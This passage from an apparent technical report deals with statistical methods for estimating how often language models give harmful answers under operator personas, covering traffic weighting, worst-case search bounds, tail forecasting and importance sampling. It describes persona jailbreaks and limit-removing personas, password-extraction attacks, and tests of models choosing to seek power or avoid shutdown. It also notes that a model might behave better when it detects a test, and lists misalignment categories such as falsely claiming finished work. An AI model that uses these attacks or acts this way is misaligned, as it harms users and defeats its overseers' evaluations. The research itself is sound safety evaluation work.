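Only OpenAI has the conversations needed to repeat the main study. To see how well an outsider could do a similar study, its researchers also replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset of chats from April 2023 to May 2024. WildChat's creators gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for permission to publish their conversations.

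For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, forecasts from WildChat conversations, which were two to three years old, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would have the higher rate in a category 63.9% of the time, so the older conversations still had some predictive value.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the actual rate. The forecasts were much worse for six categories related to agents, such as lying about tools and claiming to have finished work, with reported errors about 37 times larger than in the rest. This is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6-fold for all eight misalignment categories, including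 these six, so the two figures must rest on different calculations. Weaker forecasts for the agentic categories are still plausible, because about two-thirds of the WildChat conversations used had no more than two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting.

They also compared ordinary conversations with adversarial testing. They sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 Thinking to flag replies as misaligned. For 11 of the models, they also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations to draw out serious misbehaviour. The two methods ranked these 11 almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.973.

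The choice between average and adversarial testing can still matter. If newer models are generally better behaved, almost any two tests will rank models similarly. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest that ordinary failures, such as complying too readily, may largely determine Petri's overall score. A developer deciding whether to release one model needs to know the size of the risk, and two methods can rank models identically while giving rates that differ by a factor of hundreds.

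WildChat can't supply persona weights either. Its conversations came from a single free chat service, so they don't show how many people use a companion app or a tutoring site.

### Who knows the persona traffic weights

A company that runs a model for operators receives the system prompt with each request, so in principle it could group the prompts and count the traffic in each group, though privacy agreements may prevent it from reading or keeping the prompts. Each operator can count only its own product's traffic. If a model's weights are public, nobody has complete records, because people can run the model on their own computers. Outside evaluators have to estimate the traffic weights from studies that measure something else.

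The largest of these studies is *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), which covers over 100 trillion tokens. It was written by staff of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of models. Role-play accounted for about 52% of the tokens on open-weight models, meaning those whose weights are public. These models had only about a third of OpenRouter's traffic by late 2025, so role-play on them was about 17% of the total. The overall share of role-play must be higher, because proprietary models handled around 42% of role-play tokens at that time, but it can't be calculated exactly from these figures.

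The role-play label also doesn't correspond to persona use, because an automated classifier assigned it from the topic of the prompt. A maths tutor with a name and a personality would probably count as education. The definition of role-play isn't settled either. Aubakirova and colleagues include adult content in the paper, where it makes up about 15% of role-play tokens, but list it as a separate category in the web version. The classifier was run on about 0.25% of requests, all from customers who had agreed to share data. OpenRouter's customers also chose a service with hundreds of models, so they may differ from the users of any one popular app.

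The best data on traffic to individual characters come from Character.AI, a site where people create chatbots for others to talk to. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* (Lee and Joseph, 2025) uses data on about 3 million characters, collected between July 2024 and January 2025. The most popular 1.6% of them, roughly 48,000, had over 80% of all interactions. The median character had 373 interactions, and the most popular had 457 million.

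A count of persona prompts is therefore a very poor measure of use. An evaluator who picked characters at random from this collection would spend 98.4% of the tests on characters that together account for less than a fifth of the interactions. On average, a character in the popular group gets about 250 times as much use as one outside it. In the invented deployment, making the same mistake by giving each of the four groups equal weight would produce an average of about 0.0128, or 115 times the true figure.

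The concentration also makes evaluation easier, since testing 48,000 characters would cover about four-fifths of use. But the remaining fifth is spread over nearly 3 million characters, and the data can't show whether these are more dangerous, because Lee and Joseph studied what creators wrote and not what the chatbots replied. They found users by following links from creators featured on the home page and took at most five characters from each, so their sample probably underrepresents creators with hundreds of characters. The interaction counts are also lifetime totals, so an old character can have a high count even if few people still use it. Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chat in November 2025, after the data collection ended, which could have changed its traffic considerably.

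Collections of system prompts have no traffic data. Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, studied 407 prompts from 62 companies, most of them leaked and impossible to verify. Their classifier assigned 58% of the words to instructions about tools and only 2.9% to identity or persona. A few words can set a persona, so the low share doesn't show that personas are rare or unimportant. Each prompt counts once, whether millions of people use it or only a handful, and a product has to attract some attention before anyone extracts its prompt.

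The collection is more useful for checking whether a test uses realistic prompts. For five Claude models, Patsakis and colleagues compared the system prompts that Anthropic publishes with leaked versions. The leaked ones were 6.6 times as long on average, mostly because of added instructions about tools. If the leaks are accurate, an outsider who tests a persona with only the published text leaves out most of the model's usual system prompt.

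### How drift changes the average

Even perfect traffic weights go out of date. If a share δ of all traffic moves from persona i to persona j, and the rates under each persona stay the same, the average changes by

ΔA = δ [r(j) − r(i)]

A shift between two safe personas therefore barely matters, while a small shift towards a dangerous one can matter a great deal. In the invented deployment, suppose that the limit-removing personas grow from 0.1% to 1% of traffic at the plain assistant's expense. Then δ is 0.009, and

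ΔA = 0.009 × (0.05 − 0.00001) = 0.00045

The average rises about fivefold, from 0.000111 to 0.000561, even though the model has not changed. The table shows the effect of other shifts in traffic, all of which reduce the plain assistant's share.

| Change in traffic | New average | Harmful responses a day | Multiple of original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000111 | 1,110 | 1 |
| Professional roles grow from 25% to 35% | 0.000112 | 1,120 | 1.01 |
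| Companions and characters double to 9.8% | 0.000160 | 1,595 | 1.4 |
| Limit-removing personas grow to 0.5% | 0.000311 | 3,110 | 2.8 |
| Limit-removing personas grow to 1% | 0.000561 | 5,609 | 5.1 |
| Limit-removing personas grow to 2% | 0.001061 | 10,608 | 9.6 |

Moving 10% of all traffic to the professional roles adds about ten harmful responses a day, while moving less than 1% to the limit-removing personas adds about 4,500. The traffic-weighted average doubles when the limit-removing personas' share of traffic grows by 0.22 percentage points, a change that would be hard to notice in a chart of overall use.

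A fivefold error from drift would be twice as large as the worst effect of changing traffic that Williams and colleagues found. But use can change quickly. On OpenRouter, programming grew from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to over 50% late in the year, and proprietary models' share of role-play fell from about 70% in May to 42%. The mix of tasks on xAI's models broadened suddenly in late November, which Aubakirova and colleagues attribute to free access through consumer apps. These are broad categories, and a small group can grow tenfold far more easily than a large one. But none of these studies tracks personas written to remove limits, so a tenfold rise in their use is a scenario to plan for rather than a forecast.

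An evaluator who has measured each group separately can update the average without retesting the model by putting the new traffic shares into Σ w(s) r(s). A single average from a uniform sample can't be updated this way unless the evaluator recorded which persona each response came from. The update assumes that the rate within each group stays the same, which may not hold if new users make more dangerous requests or write more effective prompts. The developer would then have to sample the growing group again, starting with the limit-removing personas, since their share and rate affect the total most.

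## Whether a search establishes a worst-case bound

Suppose a search finds a persona under which the model answers harmfully 30% of the time. The worst-case rate M must then be at least 30%. This lower bound holds no matter what the search missed, because a worse persona could only raise M.

The measured rate needs a margin for chance. If the evaluator tries the persona on 200 fresh requests and gets 60 harmful answers, M is at least about 25%, with 95% confidence. Someone should also read the 60 answers, because false alarms from the judge would inflate the bound. The evaluator still doesn't know how likely anyone is to use this persona. As *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out, a search reveals where and how a model fails, but not how probable the failure is under a stated distribution of prompts.

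A developer deciding on a release usually wants an upper bound, a rate that no persona exceeds. A search that finds nothing doesn't provide one, because M also depends on the personas the search never tried. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) mentions two ways for a search to miss a behaviour: it can explore the wrong kind of prompt, or it can get stuck on a prompt that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. For example, a search that keeps rewriting English job descriptions may never try a persona in Welsh.

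Kaur (2026) makes a more general version of this argument in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If a model misbehaves only on a certain kind of prompt, the test set might contain almost none of that kind while users send little else. A clean test therefore does not bound harm in deployment unless the evaluator assumes something about how the test prompts relate to users' prompts. The problem is worse for M, which a single untested persona can raise.

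Small changes in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* used a language model to paraphrase 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to get around refusals. One request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, had roughly a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4, a small open model, but one of its paraphrases had a 19% chance. The paper also shows that a search can miss harm by taking too few samples. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its single most likely reply, it answered 1.6% of 313 requests harmfully. With 10,000 random replies per request, it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once.

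### What would give an upper bound

An evaluator can get an upper bound by testing every persona in S, if S is small and fixed. Suppose operators must choose from a menu of 50 personas. The evaluator tests each on 300 requests drawn at random from the relevant mix, for a total of 15,000 responses, and none is harmful. A persona with a harm rate of 1% or more would have had at most a 4.9% chance of producing no harmful responses, since 0.99^300 = 0.049. So the evaluator can be 95% confident that M is below 1%.

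Testing 50 personas doesn't require a stricter test for each one than testing a single persona would. Whichever persona is the worst has to pass its own test, and its chance of passing doesn't depend on how many others there are. With 500 personas, the evaluator would still need 300 responses per persona, which is ten times as many in total.

This doesn't work if operators write their own persona prompts. Even a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10^600 sequences of 200 words. Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test.

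The alternative to searching is a proof that covers every allowed prompt. Nobody has one for a general-purpose language model, and attempting one would first require a mathematically precise definition of "harmful". Proving things about the software around the model is easier. If a filter blocks every response that contains a phrase from a fixed list, no persona can get those phrases to the user. But a persona might still get the model to give the same information in other words, so the proof would not bound the rate of harm.

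### Selection bias in the highest score

Even the lower bound can be wrong if the evaluator takes it straight from the search. Suppose a search tests 200 personas 100 times each, and all of them have a true rate of 5%. The chance that a given persona produces 12 or more harmful responses is only about 0.43%. But the chance that at least one of the 200 does so is

1 − (1 − 0.0043)^200 ≈ 0.58

So in over half of repeats, the highest observed rate is 12% or more, although no persona has a true rate above 5%. With 20 personas this would happen about 8% of the time, and with 2,000 it would be almost certain. The standard 95% confidence interval doesn't correct for this. For 12 harmful responses out of 100, that interval is 6.4% to 20.0%, which excludes the true rate, because the formula is valid only if the evaluator chose the persona before seeing the results.

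Retesting the winner on fresh requests removes the bias, because its luck in the search doesn't carry over to the new sample. If the evaluator collects 400 new responses, on average 20 will be harmful, and the measured rate will usually be between 3% and 7%. The retest needs only 2% as many responses as the search, which used 20,000.

The evaluator has to leave the search results out of the final estimate. Combining the 12 harmful responses in 100 from the search with a typical 20 in 400 from the retest would give 6.4%, which is still too high. Some of the bias returns if the evaluator retests ten finalists and reports the highest rate, which would average about 6.7% here. To avoid this, the evaluator can test the highest-scoring finalist on a third sample, or use a stricter confidence level for each finalist.

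The bias is much smaller when one persona has a far higher true rate than the rest. If one has a true rate of 30% and the other 199 have 5%, the search will almost always pick the right one, and its score will be about right on average. But the evaluator doesn't know beforehand whether one persona stands out like this, and a retest takes little extra work either way.

### Scores that rise with the number of tries

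Many red-teaming studies count a request as a success for the attacker if at least one variant of the attack worked. A persona search could use the same rule and report the share of requests for which at least one persona obtained a harmful answer. This score rises with the number of personas because each one is another attempt. If every persona has an independent 1% chance of obtaining a harmful answer to each request, the score is about 10% for 10 personas, 63% for 100 and 99% for 500, although M is 1% in all three cases. The score measures what somebody could get by trying every persona, which may be worth knowing, but it isn't a worst-case rate for any single persona.

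The share of requests on which at least one persona succeeds depends on how many personas the evaluator tries, so it can't be used to compare models that were searched unequally. Suppose an evaluator tries 50 personas on one model, each with a 2% chance of eliciting a harmful response per request, and 500 on another, each with a 0.5% chance. If the personas succeed independently, at least one succeeds on about 64% of requests to the first model and 92% of requests to the second. The second model looks worse, although each persona is only a quarter as likely to succeed against it.

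Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in a study of attacks on a Llama 2 model, which had reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for an older one. The new method generated 392 responses to each request, eight under each of 49 sampling settings, and the study scored it on the best of them. The older method got one response. It revises a piece of added text 500 times, so a fairer test would have let it use 392 of those versions.

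They also looked at a study that gave 17 attack methods about 50 tries per request but gave the plain requests only one. They sent the same 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, at a high temperature, and at least one reply counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. The best attack in the original study had scored 88% against this model, and most of the others below 60%. The judges weren't identical, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the apparent power of these attacks came from the number of tries.

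Researchers running a persona search should therefore test the model without a persona as many times per request as they test it with all the personas combined. If one try with each of 100 personas produces a harmful answer to 63% of requests, and 100 tries without a persona produce one for 60%, the personas have added very little.

The bound also depends on what the search counts as harm. In *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a persona that cut GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate on one benchmark from 98.7% to 1.3%, but raised the share of answers judged harmful only from 4.8% to 5.0%. Counting every non-refusal as harmful would have put the lower bound on M near 99% instead of 5%.

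### What a random sample can bound

Random sampling can't give an upper bound on M either, but it can limit how much traffic runs under bad personas. The evaluator chooses a threshold, such as a harmful output rate of 1%, draws 300 prompts at random from traffic, and measures the rate under each one accurately. If all 300 are below the threshold, then with 95% confidence less than 1% of traffic is above it. The arithmetic is the same as for the menu of personas: if 1% of traffic exceeded the threshold, 300 random draws would miss all of it only 4.9% of the time. (Kaur gives the exact minimum as 299.)

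The evaluator doesn't have to know what makes a persona dangerous or how many different personas there are. But measuring each rate accurately takes many responses. One option is to require 300 clean responses under every prompt, or 90,000 in total. A prompt with a rate above 1% could still pass by chance, which loosens the bound slightly, from 1% of traffic to about 1.05%. A fairly safe persona can also fail, which is a larger problem. One with a true rate of 0.1%, like the companions in the invented deployment, would have about a 25% chance of producing at least one harmful response in 300, and the evaluator would then have to test it further.

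The bound also doesn't limit how bad the remaining 1% of traffic could be. In the invented deployment, the limit-removing personas account for 0.1% of traffic, so 300 random prompts would include none of them 74% of the time. Ruling out a share of 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts, and ruling out a share of 0.001% takes about 300,000. These calculations don't cover personas that people start using after the sample is taken, such as one posted on a forum the following week.

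### Forecasting the worst prompt

A sample of three hundred prompts is very unlikely to include a one-in-a-million prompt. But the most dangerous prompts in the sample might help predict how dangerous the rarer ones are. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, deals with this kind of prediction, and Jones and colleagues applied it to language models.

They start with p, the probability that a given prompt obtains a certain harmful output. This is more informative than a single response, because a prompt with a p of 0.01 is more worrying than one with a p of 0.00001, even if both happen to get a refusal. They convert each p to a score,

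ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which rises as p rises. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. For the highest scores, theory suggests that the logarithm of this share often falls roughly in a straight line:

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the sample and extend it to rarer prompts.

For example, if one prompt in 100 has a p of at least 0.1% and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 1%, then −ln p falls by a third between these two points, from 6.9 to 4.6. A straight line in ψ means that −ln p falls by a third of its current value each time prompts become ten times rarer.

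| How rare the prompt is | p is at least | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One in 100 | 0.1% | Sample |
| One in 1,000 | 1% | Sample |
| One in 10,000 | 4.6% | Forecast |
| One in 100,000 | 13% | Forecast |
| One in a million | 26% | Forecast |

Even if no prompt in a sample of 1,000 has more than a 1% chance of producing harm, the sample could therefore lead to a forecast that the worst of a million prompts will produce harm about a quarter of the time.

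Jones and colleagues tested the method on questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual figure 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, fitting a bell curve to all the scores, was too low about twice as often.

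A factor of ten is a wide margin, and the average error on a logarithmic scale was about fiftyfold. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, some must have been off by factors in the thousands. Most of the tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but is much lower than the probability that the model gives any harmful answer.

Another of their experiments is closer to a persona search. They generated about 100,000 system prompts by combining 21 subject areas, such as medicine and sales, with 15 tones, such as patient and authoritative, at different levels of detail. They then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. They forecast the highest probability of the bad option under any system prompt, and these forecasts were off by 0.05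 on average. The average error was 0.14 on questions where no prompt in the sample had raised this probability above 0.5, which is where a developer most needs a forecast. These results are encouraging, but choosing an option on a test is different from acting on it, and the prompts described ordinary assistants, not personas written to remove limits.

Even an accurate forecast of this kind isn't a bound on M, because it predicts only the worst of the next n prompts drawn from the same distribution as the sample. A sample of polite assistants gives a forecast for the worst polite assistant. Jones and colleagues assume that the evaluation and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and they acknowledge that people who want to misuse a model may adapt their prompts to its behavior.

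Later tests have had mixed results. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* used 30% of its paraphrased requests to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and the predictions were good. But this was a fairly easy test, because the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first and a random split puts paraphrases of nearly every request in both.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real user prompts from WildChat that were marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The worst-case forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they picked to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was about one-sixtieth of the highest probability among 2,050 others.

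Schwarzer and Niekum show that the forecast can fail badly when deployment includes a rare kind of prompt that the sample lacks. In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were attacks optimised to extract it. A sample of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. A line fitted to the ordinary prompts could not predict the effect of the attacks. The limit-removing personas in the invented deployment would cause the same problem, because they are rare and the model behaves very differently under them. They add that if a model's behaviour on common prompts carries little information about its behaviour on rare ones, no forecasting method that uses only the common ones can work.

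The forecasts were even worse when the sample and the deployment came from different distributions. The squared error rose more than fourfold when Schwarzer and Niekum drew the sample only from the mildest kind of password prompt and the deployment from the other kinds.

Their solution is to train the model until the forecasts become accurate. In the password experiment, this reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less likely. They have tested it only on models with up to 8 billion parameters and only on the kinds of prompts used in training. A developer could use this method for known types of dangerous persona, but there is no evidence yet that it would make the model's behaviour predictable with types nobody has thought of.

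### What a failed search is worth

A failed search can still be good evidence that a model is safe. Kaur argues that its value depends on how well the search separates unsafe models from safe ones. Let q₁ be the probability that the search finds harm if the model is unsafe, and q₀ the probability that it finds harm if the model is acceptably safe. When a search finds nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe should be multiplied by

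(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)

Suppose the evaluator starts with even odds, and the search has a q₁ of 0.9 and a q₀ of 0.1. A clean result multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, so the probability that the model is unsafe falls from 50% to 10%. Now suppose q₀ is 0.85 instead, because the search turns up something objectionable in almost any model. Five clean results multiply the odds by (0.1/0.15)^5, or about 0.13, which leaves a probability of about 12%. One clean result from the first search therefore lowers the probability slightly more than five from the second, even though both searches succeed equally often against unsafe models. These rates are illustrative, and Kaur doesn't claim that any published method achieves them.

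A persona search will have a high q₀ if S includes prompts that dictate a harmful passage for the model to repeat, since nearly every model would fail on them. The same is true if the judge flags harmless fiction. An evaluator who wants a failed search to be informative should exclude such prompts and check the judge before starting.

The formula for several searches also requires them to be independent. Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial, because each attempt builds on the results of earlier ones. A search that tests 4,000 personas, each adapted from the last, is therefore a single trial. To run a second trial, the evaluator has to start again with a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over from the first.

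Evaluators can estimate q₁ with a positive control, which is a model already known to be unsafe. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. To test a persona search, a developer could train a copy of the model to misbehave under a few personas, then give it to a search team that doesn't know which ones. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a model known to be safe. Kaur suggests using an upper limit for q₀ instead, which understates the value of a clean result.

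A positive control could also turn a failed search into an upper bound, if we assume that real harmful personas are as easy to find as the planted ones. Suppose the secret characters all have harmful output rates above 5%, and the search finds each of them at least 95% of the time. Under that assumption, a search of the actual model that finds no persona above 5% gives 95% confidence that M is at most 5%. The assumption is a large one, because the developer can only plant personas that somebody has thought of, and the real ones could be harder to find. The actual model might also detect the test and behave better than the copy did, in which case q₁ would be too high and the bound too low.

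## Combining both methods under a fixed budget

An evaluator with a budget of 20,000 responses can divide them between measuring average harm and searching for the worst case. Each method needs its own sample, because the average requires responses drawn from traffic, while the search can try personas that nobody has deployed. But the evaluator can use what the search shows about dangerous personas to measure the average with fewer responses.

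### Using a search to improve the average

Suppose a search on the invented deployment finds a dangerous companion whose prompt tells the model never to break character and to treat every question as part of the story. Nobody has deployed this exact prompt, so it adds nothing to the average, but some operators may have written companions with the same two instructions. The evaluator can look for those instructions in the logged prompts, draw the matching prompts more often than their share of traffic, and correct for the oversampling with the importance-sampling weights p(s)/q(s). The estimate stays unbiased however good or bad the search was, as long as every other prompt still has some chance of being drawn.

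The gain in precision can be large enough to make up for the budget spent on the search. In an earlier variant of the example, 2% of companion traffic ran under personas with a harmful output rate of 0.0451, and the rest ran under personas with a rate of 0.0001. With 14,000 draws and the best split among the four groups, the average has a relative standard error of about 39%. If the evaluator can also identify the dangerous 2%, the error falls to about 32%, which would otherwise take 20,000 draws. If the two instructions identify only half of the dangerous companions, the error is about 36%. The estimate is still unbiased, because the other half are still sampled along with the ordinary companions.

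The evaluator should fix the selection probabilities before drawing the final sample. The evaluator should also leave responses from the search out of the average, because the search's prompts, like hand-picked hard cases, have no known probability of selection.

Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling as a possibility for future versions of OpenAI's replays of old conversations. It would work in the same way, with a correction for the bias, but they don't test it.

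### Defensive mixtures

A search can also mislead the evaluator into a proposal as extreme as the earlier one, which gave 90% of the draws to the limit-removing personas and did far worse than random sampling. A defensive mixture guards against this by taking some of the draws from ordinary traffic:

q(s) = (1 − λ) p(s) + λ g(s)

Here p is the distribution of traffic, g is a distribution that favours suspected failures, and λ is the share of draws that come from g. Since q(s) is never less than (1 − λ) p(s), no weight can exceed a fixed limit:

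p(s)/q(s) ≤ 1/(1 − λ)

The evaluator has to use the whole mixture q in the weight, even for a prompt that happened to come from the traffic half.

The mixture also limits the variance. In the variance formula for importance sampling, the sum Σ p(s)² r(s)/q(s) is at most A/(1 − λ). When harm is rare, the relative standard error is therefore at most 1/√(1 − λ) times that of random sampling, or 1.41 times when λ is 0.5. The table shows the error for the invented deployment with 20,000 draws, where g is the extreme proposal.

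| Share of draws from g (λ) | Largest possible weight | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 67% |
| 0.25 | 1.33 | 49% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 73% |
| 1 | No fixed limit | 160% |

Even this poor g improves on random sampling if the evaluator takes at least half of the draws from traffic. This protection adds little error when g is good. With the best possible g, taking half of the draws from traffic raises the error from 32% to 35%.

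### Learning where failures are likely

The evaluator still has to choose g. They can read the worst personas and guess what these have in common, or have a program learn g from past failures. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, used a program for two simulated agents, one that drove a car and one that kept a humanoid body standing. The typical humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Collecting enough falls to learn from would have taken far more episodes than the 300,000 used to train it, so the researchers trained a predictor on episodes from earlier versions of the agent, which had failed more often.

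The predictor estimates the chance of failure, f(x), for each starting condition x, and both the search and the average use this estimate. The search draws many starting conditions, runs the agent on the one with the highest f(x), and repeats this until the agent fails. For the median agent, finding a failure took 33 episodes in the humanoid task, compared with 110,000 under random testing, and 5 episodes in the driving task, compared with 1,000.

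To estimate the average, Uesato and colleagues drew starting conditions at random and kept each one with probability √f(x), where f(x) is the predicted failure rate. They then weighted each failure in proportion to 1/√f(x) to correct for the selection. Applied to personas, a prompt with a predicted rate of 4% would have a 20% chance of being kept, and a prompt with a predicted rate of 0.01% would have a 1% chance. The evaluator would keep the first kind 20 times as often and count each of its failures one-twentieth as much. Rejected prompts take almost no compute, because the model never has to answer them. Uesato and colleagues report that for the humanoid, this method reduced the compute needed for a reliable estimate from more than training required to a practical amount.

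Only the relative sizes of the predictions matter. If the predictor makes every chance of failure ten times too high, the mix of prompts in the sample and the estimate stay the same. An evaluator can therefore use past failures from an older, less safe model, provided that the two models fail in similar ways. The study by Li, Yang and colleagues gives some support for this assumption, since personas ranked similarly on all four of their models. The assumption is weakest when the developer has trained the new model on the old model's worst personas, because the predictor would then favour failures that training may have removed.

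Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, instead learned g from the model under test. "Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000. They point out that measuring a failure rate this low with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about 10 million random samples.

They tested three small language models on nine school maths problems. Each problem had slots for names and numbers, which gave about 100,000 equally likely versions. For each version, they took a majority vote over 4 to 24 of the model's answers and counted a failure if the vote was wrong. The failures clustered. In a problem about juggling, for example, about 82% of the failures by gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, came from versions where one of the fractions was 2/7.

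To find such clusters, they used the cross-entropy method, which works as follows:

1. Make every value in every slot equally likely.
2. Draw a batch of versions from the current proposal and find the ones that the model gets wrong.
3. Weight each failure by its original probability divided by its probability under the current proposal. Otherwise a value could look dangerous merely because the proposal favours it.
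4. For each slot, calculate each value's share of the weighted failures.
5. Move the probability of each value a tenth of the way towards that share. If the batch contained no failures, leave the proposal as it is.
6. After ten rounds, mix the proposal with the original distribution and use the mixture for importance sampling.

The slot for that fraction had 31 possible values, so 2/7 starts with a probability of about 3%. If it accounts for 82% of the weighted failures in every round, its probability rises to about 11% after one round and 55% after ten.

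Kim and colleagues measured the saving by dividing the number of random samples needed for an interval of a given width by the number their method needed. In the examples below, 10% of the final draws came from the original distribution.

| Model and problem | Answers per vote | Failure rate | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, fruit harvest | 16 | 0.095% | 156 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, fruit harvest | 4 | 0.87% | 1.06 times |
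| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, fruit harvest | 16 | 0.31% | 17 times |
| gpt-oss-20b, juggling | 24 | 0.034% | 4.5 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, popcorn | 16 | 2.6% | 1.0 times |

The 156-fold saving is exceptional. No other pair of model and problem gave a saving of more than about 17-fold, and at worst the method needed slightly more samples than random sampling. The savings also depend on good tuning. Kim and colleagues tried many batch sizes and sample sizes, kept the settings whose intervals contained the true rate about as often as they should, and reported the savings from the best of those. An evaluator testing a new model wouldn't know which settings those were.

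The method helps little when failures are spread thinly over many inputs, as in the popcorn problem, and it needs some observed failures to start. The researchers left out nine pairs of model and problem because the model had not failed on any of the 100,000 versions. The lowest rate they estimated was 0.017%, 17 times the five-nines rate.

Evaluators of personas also can't use majority votes, because a persona that gives harmful responses 5% of the time would pass almost every vote. Kim and colleagues warn that their method may be less effective without voting, because failures that occur by chance are harder to concentrate on.

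There is also a mathematical reason. Their method aims to draw each input in proportion to p × f, its original probability times its chance of failure. This is ideal if each input either always fails or never fails, which is nearly true after a vote over many answers. But when failures depend on chance, using f instead of its square root makes the method no better than random sampling in the invented deployment. A defensive mixture, with half of the draws from traffic and half in proportion to p × f, fixes most of the problem. Its error is about 36%, close to the 32% of the ideal split.

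A persona search can supply the first failures that the cross-entropy method needs. Ten batches of 500 responses from the invented deployment's traffic would contain no harmful response 57% of the time, leaving the method nothing to learn from. The evaluator could instead start it from a proposal that favours prompts similar to the worst personas from the search. Persona prompts are free text without slots, so the evaluator would also have to describe them by features, such as whether the prompt forbids refusals or sets up a fiction. The method of Kim and colleagues adjusts each slot separately, so it would work poorly when two features are dangerous only in combination.

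### Rare answers under one persona

Even when the evaluator has settled on a persona and a request, the model may give a harmful answer only once in 10,000 tries. As mentioned earlier, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* deals with this by sampling from a less safe model and reweighting. The researchers create that model by adding a fixed vector to the original's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The vector is the difference between the average activations for safe and unsafe examples. Each harmful answer from this unsafe version gets the weight

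weight = (probability of the answer from the original model)/(probability of the answer from the unsafe version)

Both probabilities are products over all the tokens in the answer, so small differences at each token can compound into extreme weights. To limit this, the researchers mixed the original model's token probabilities into those of the unsafe version. They could also let the unsafe version write only the opening tokens and have the original model finish the answer.

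They tested the method on 313 harmful requests and five open models. For most requests, 1,000 weighted answers gave about the same estimate as 10,000 ordinary ones. But the comparison left out every request for which none of the 10,000 ordinary answers was harmful, so it doesn't show how accurate the method is for the rarest failures. The method also needs the model's weights, so an outside evaluator who can only send prompts to a commercial model can't use it. It needs examples of the failure too, and Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) note in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that getting these can itself be a rare-event problem.

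Whether this helps with the average depends on why harm is rare. Let h be the probability of a harmful answer to a particular request under persona s. It varies from request to request, and its mean is r. The variance of a single response has two parts:

r(1 − r) = Var(h) + E[h(1 − h)]

Var(h) comes from differences between requests, and E[h(1 − h)] comes from chance in the model's answers to each request. A better way of sampling answers reduces only the second part. Suppose the plain assistant's rate is one in 100,000. If one request in 100,000 always gets a harmful answer and the rest never do, the second part is zero, and the evaluator can only try to choose requests better. If every request has the same one-in-100,000 chance, the second part is the whole variance, and better answer sampling could help a lot. Real traffic probably lies between these extremes, since even rewording a request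 can change h by orders of magnitude.

A newer method is meant for failures that safety training has made rare. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, compare a model's token probabilities before and after the training, then push them back in the opposite direction, past the starting point, until failures are common. They measure the failure rate there and extend a line back to the trained model:

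log P(target) ≈ log P(amplified) − distance × slope

The distance is the number of steps back to the trained model, where one step is the size of the change that training made. The slope is how much the logarithm of the failure rate rises with each step, and they estimate it from the token probabilities of the failures. In their main example, about 12% of amplified responses (124 of 1,024) failed at 5.5 steps from the trained model. If each step multiplied the rate by six, the estimate for the trained model would be 12% divided by 6^5.5, or about 0.0006%.

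Reichherzer and colleagues tested the method on insecure code written by versions of one small model, Qwen3-8B. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate they found by direct counting. Of the other four, one was about eight times too low and another five times too high. The lowest rates were a few in 100,000. Each amplified batch had about 1,000 labelled responses. Choosing how far to amplify took more responses than that, but nobody had to label them.

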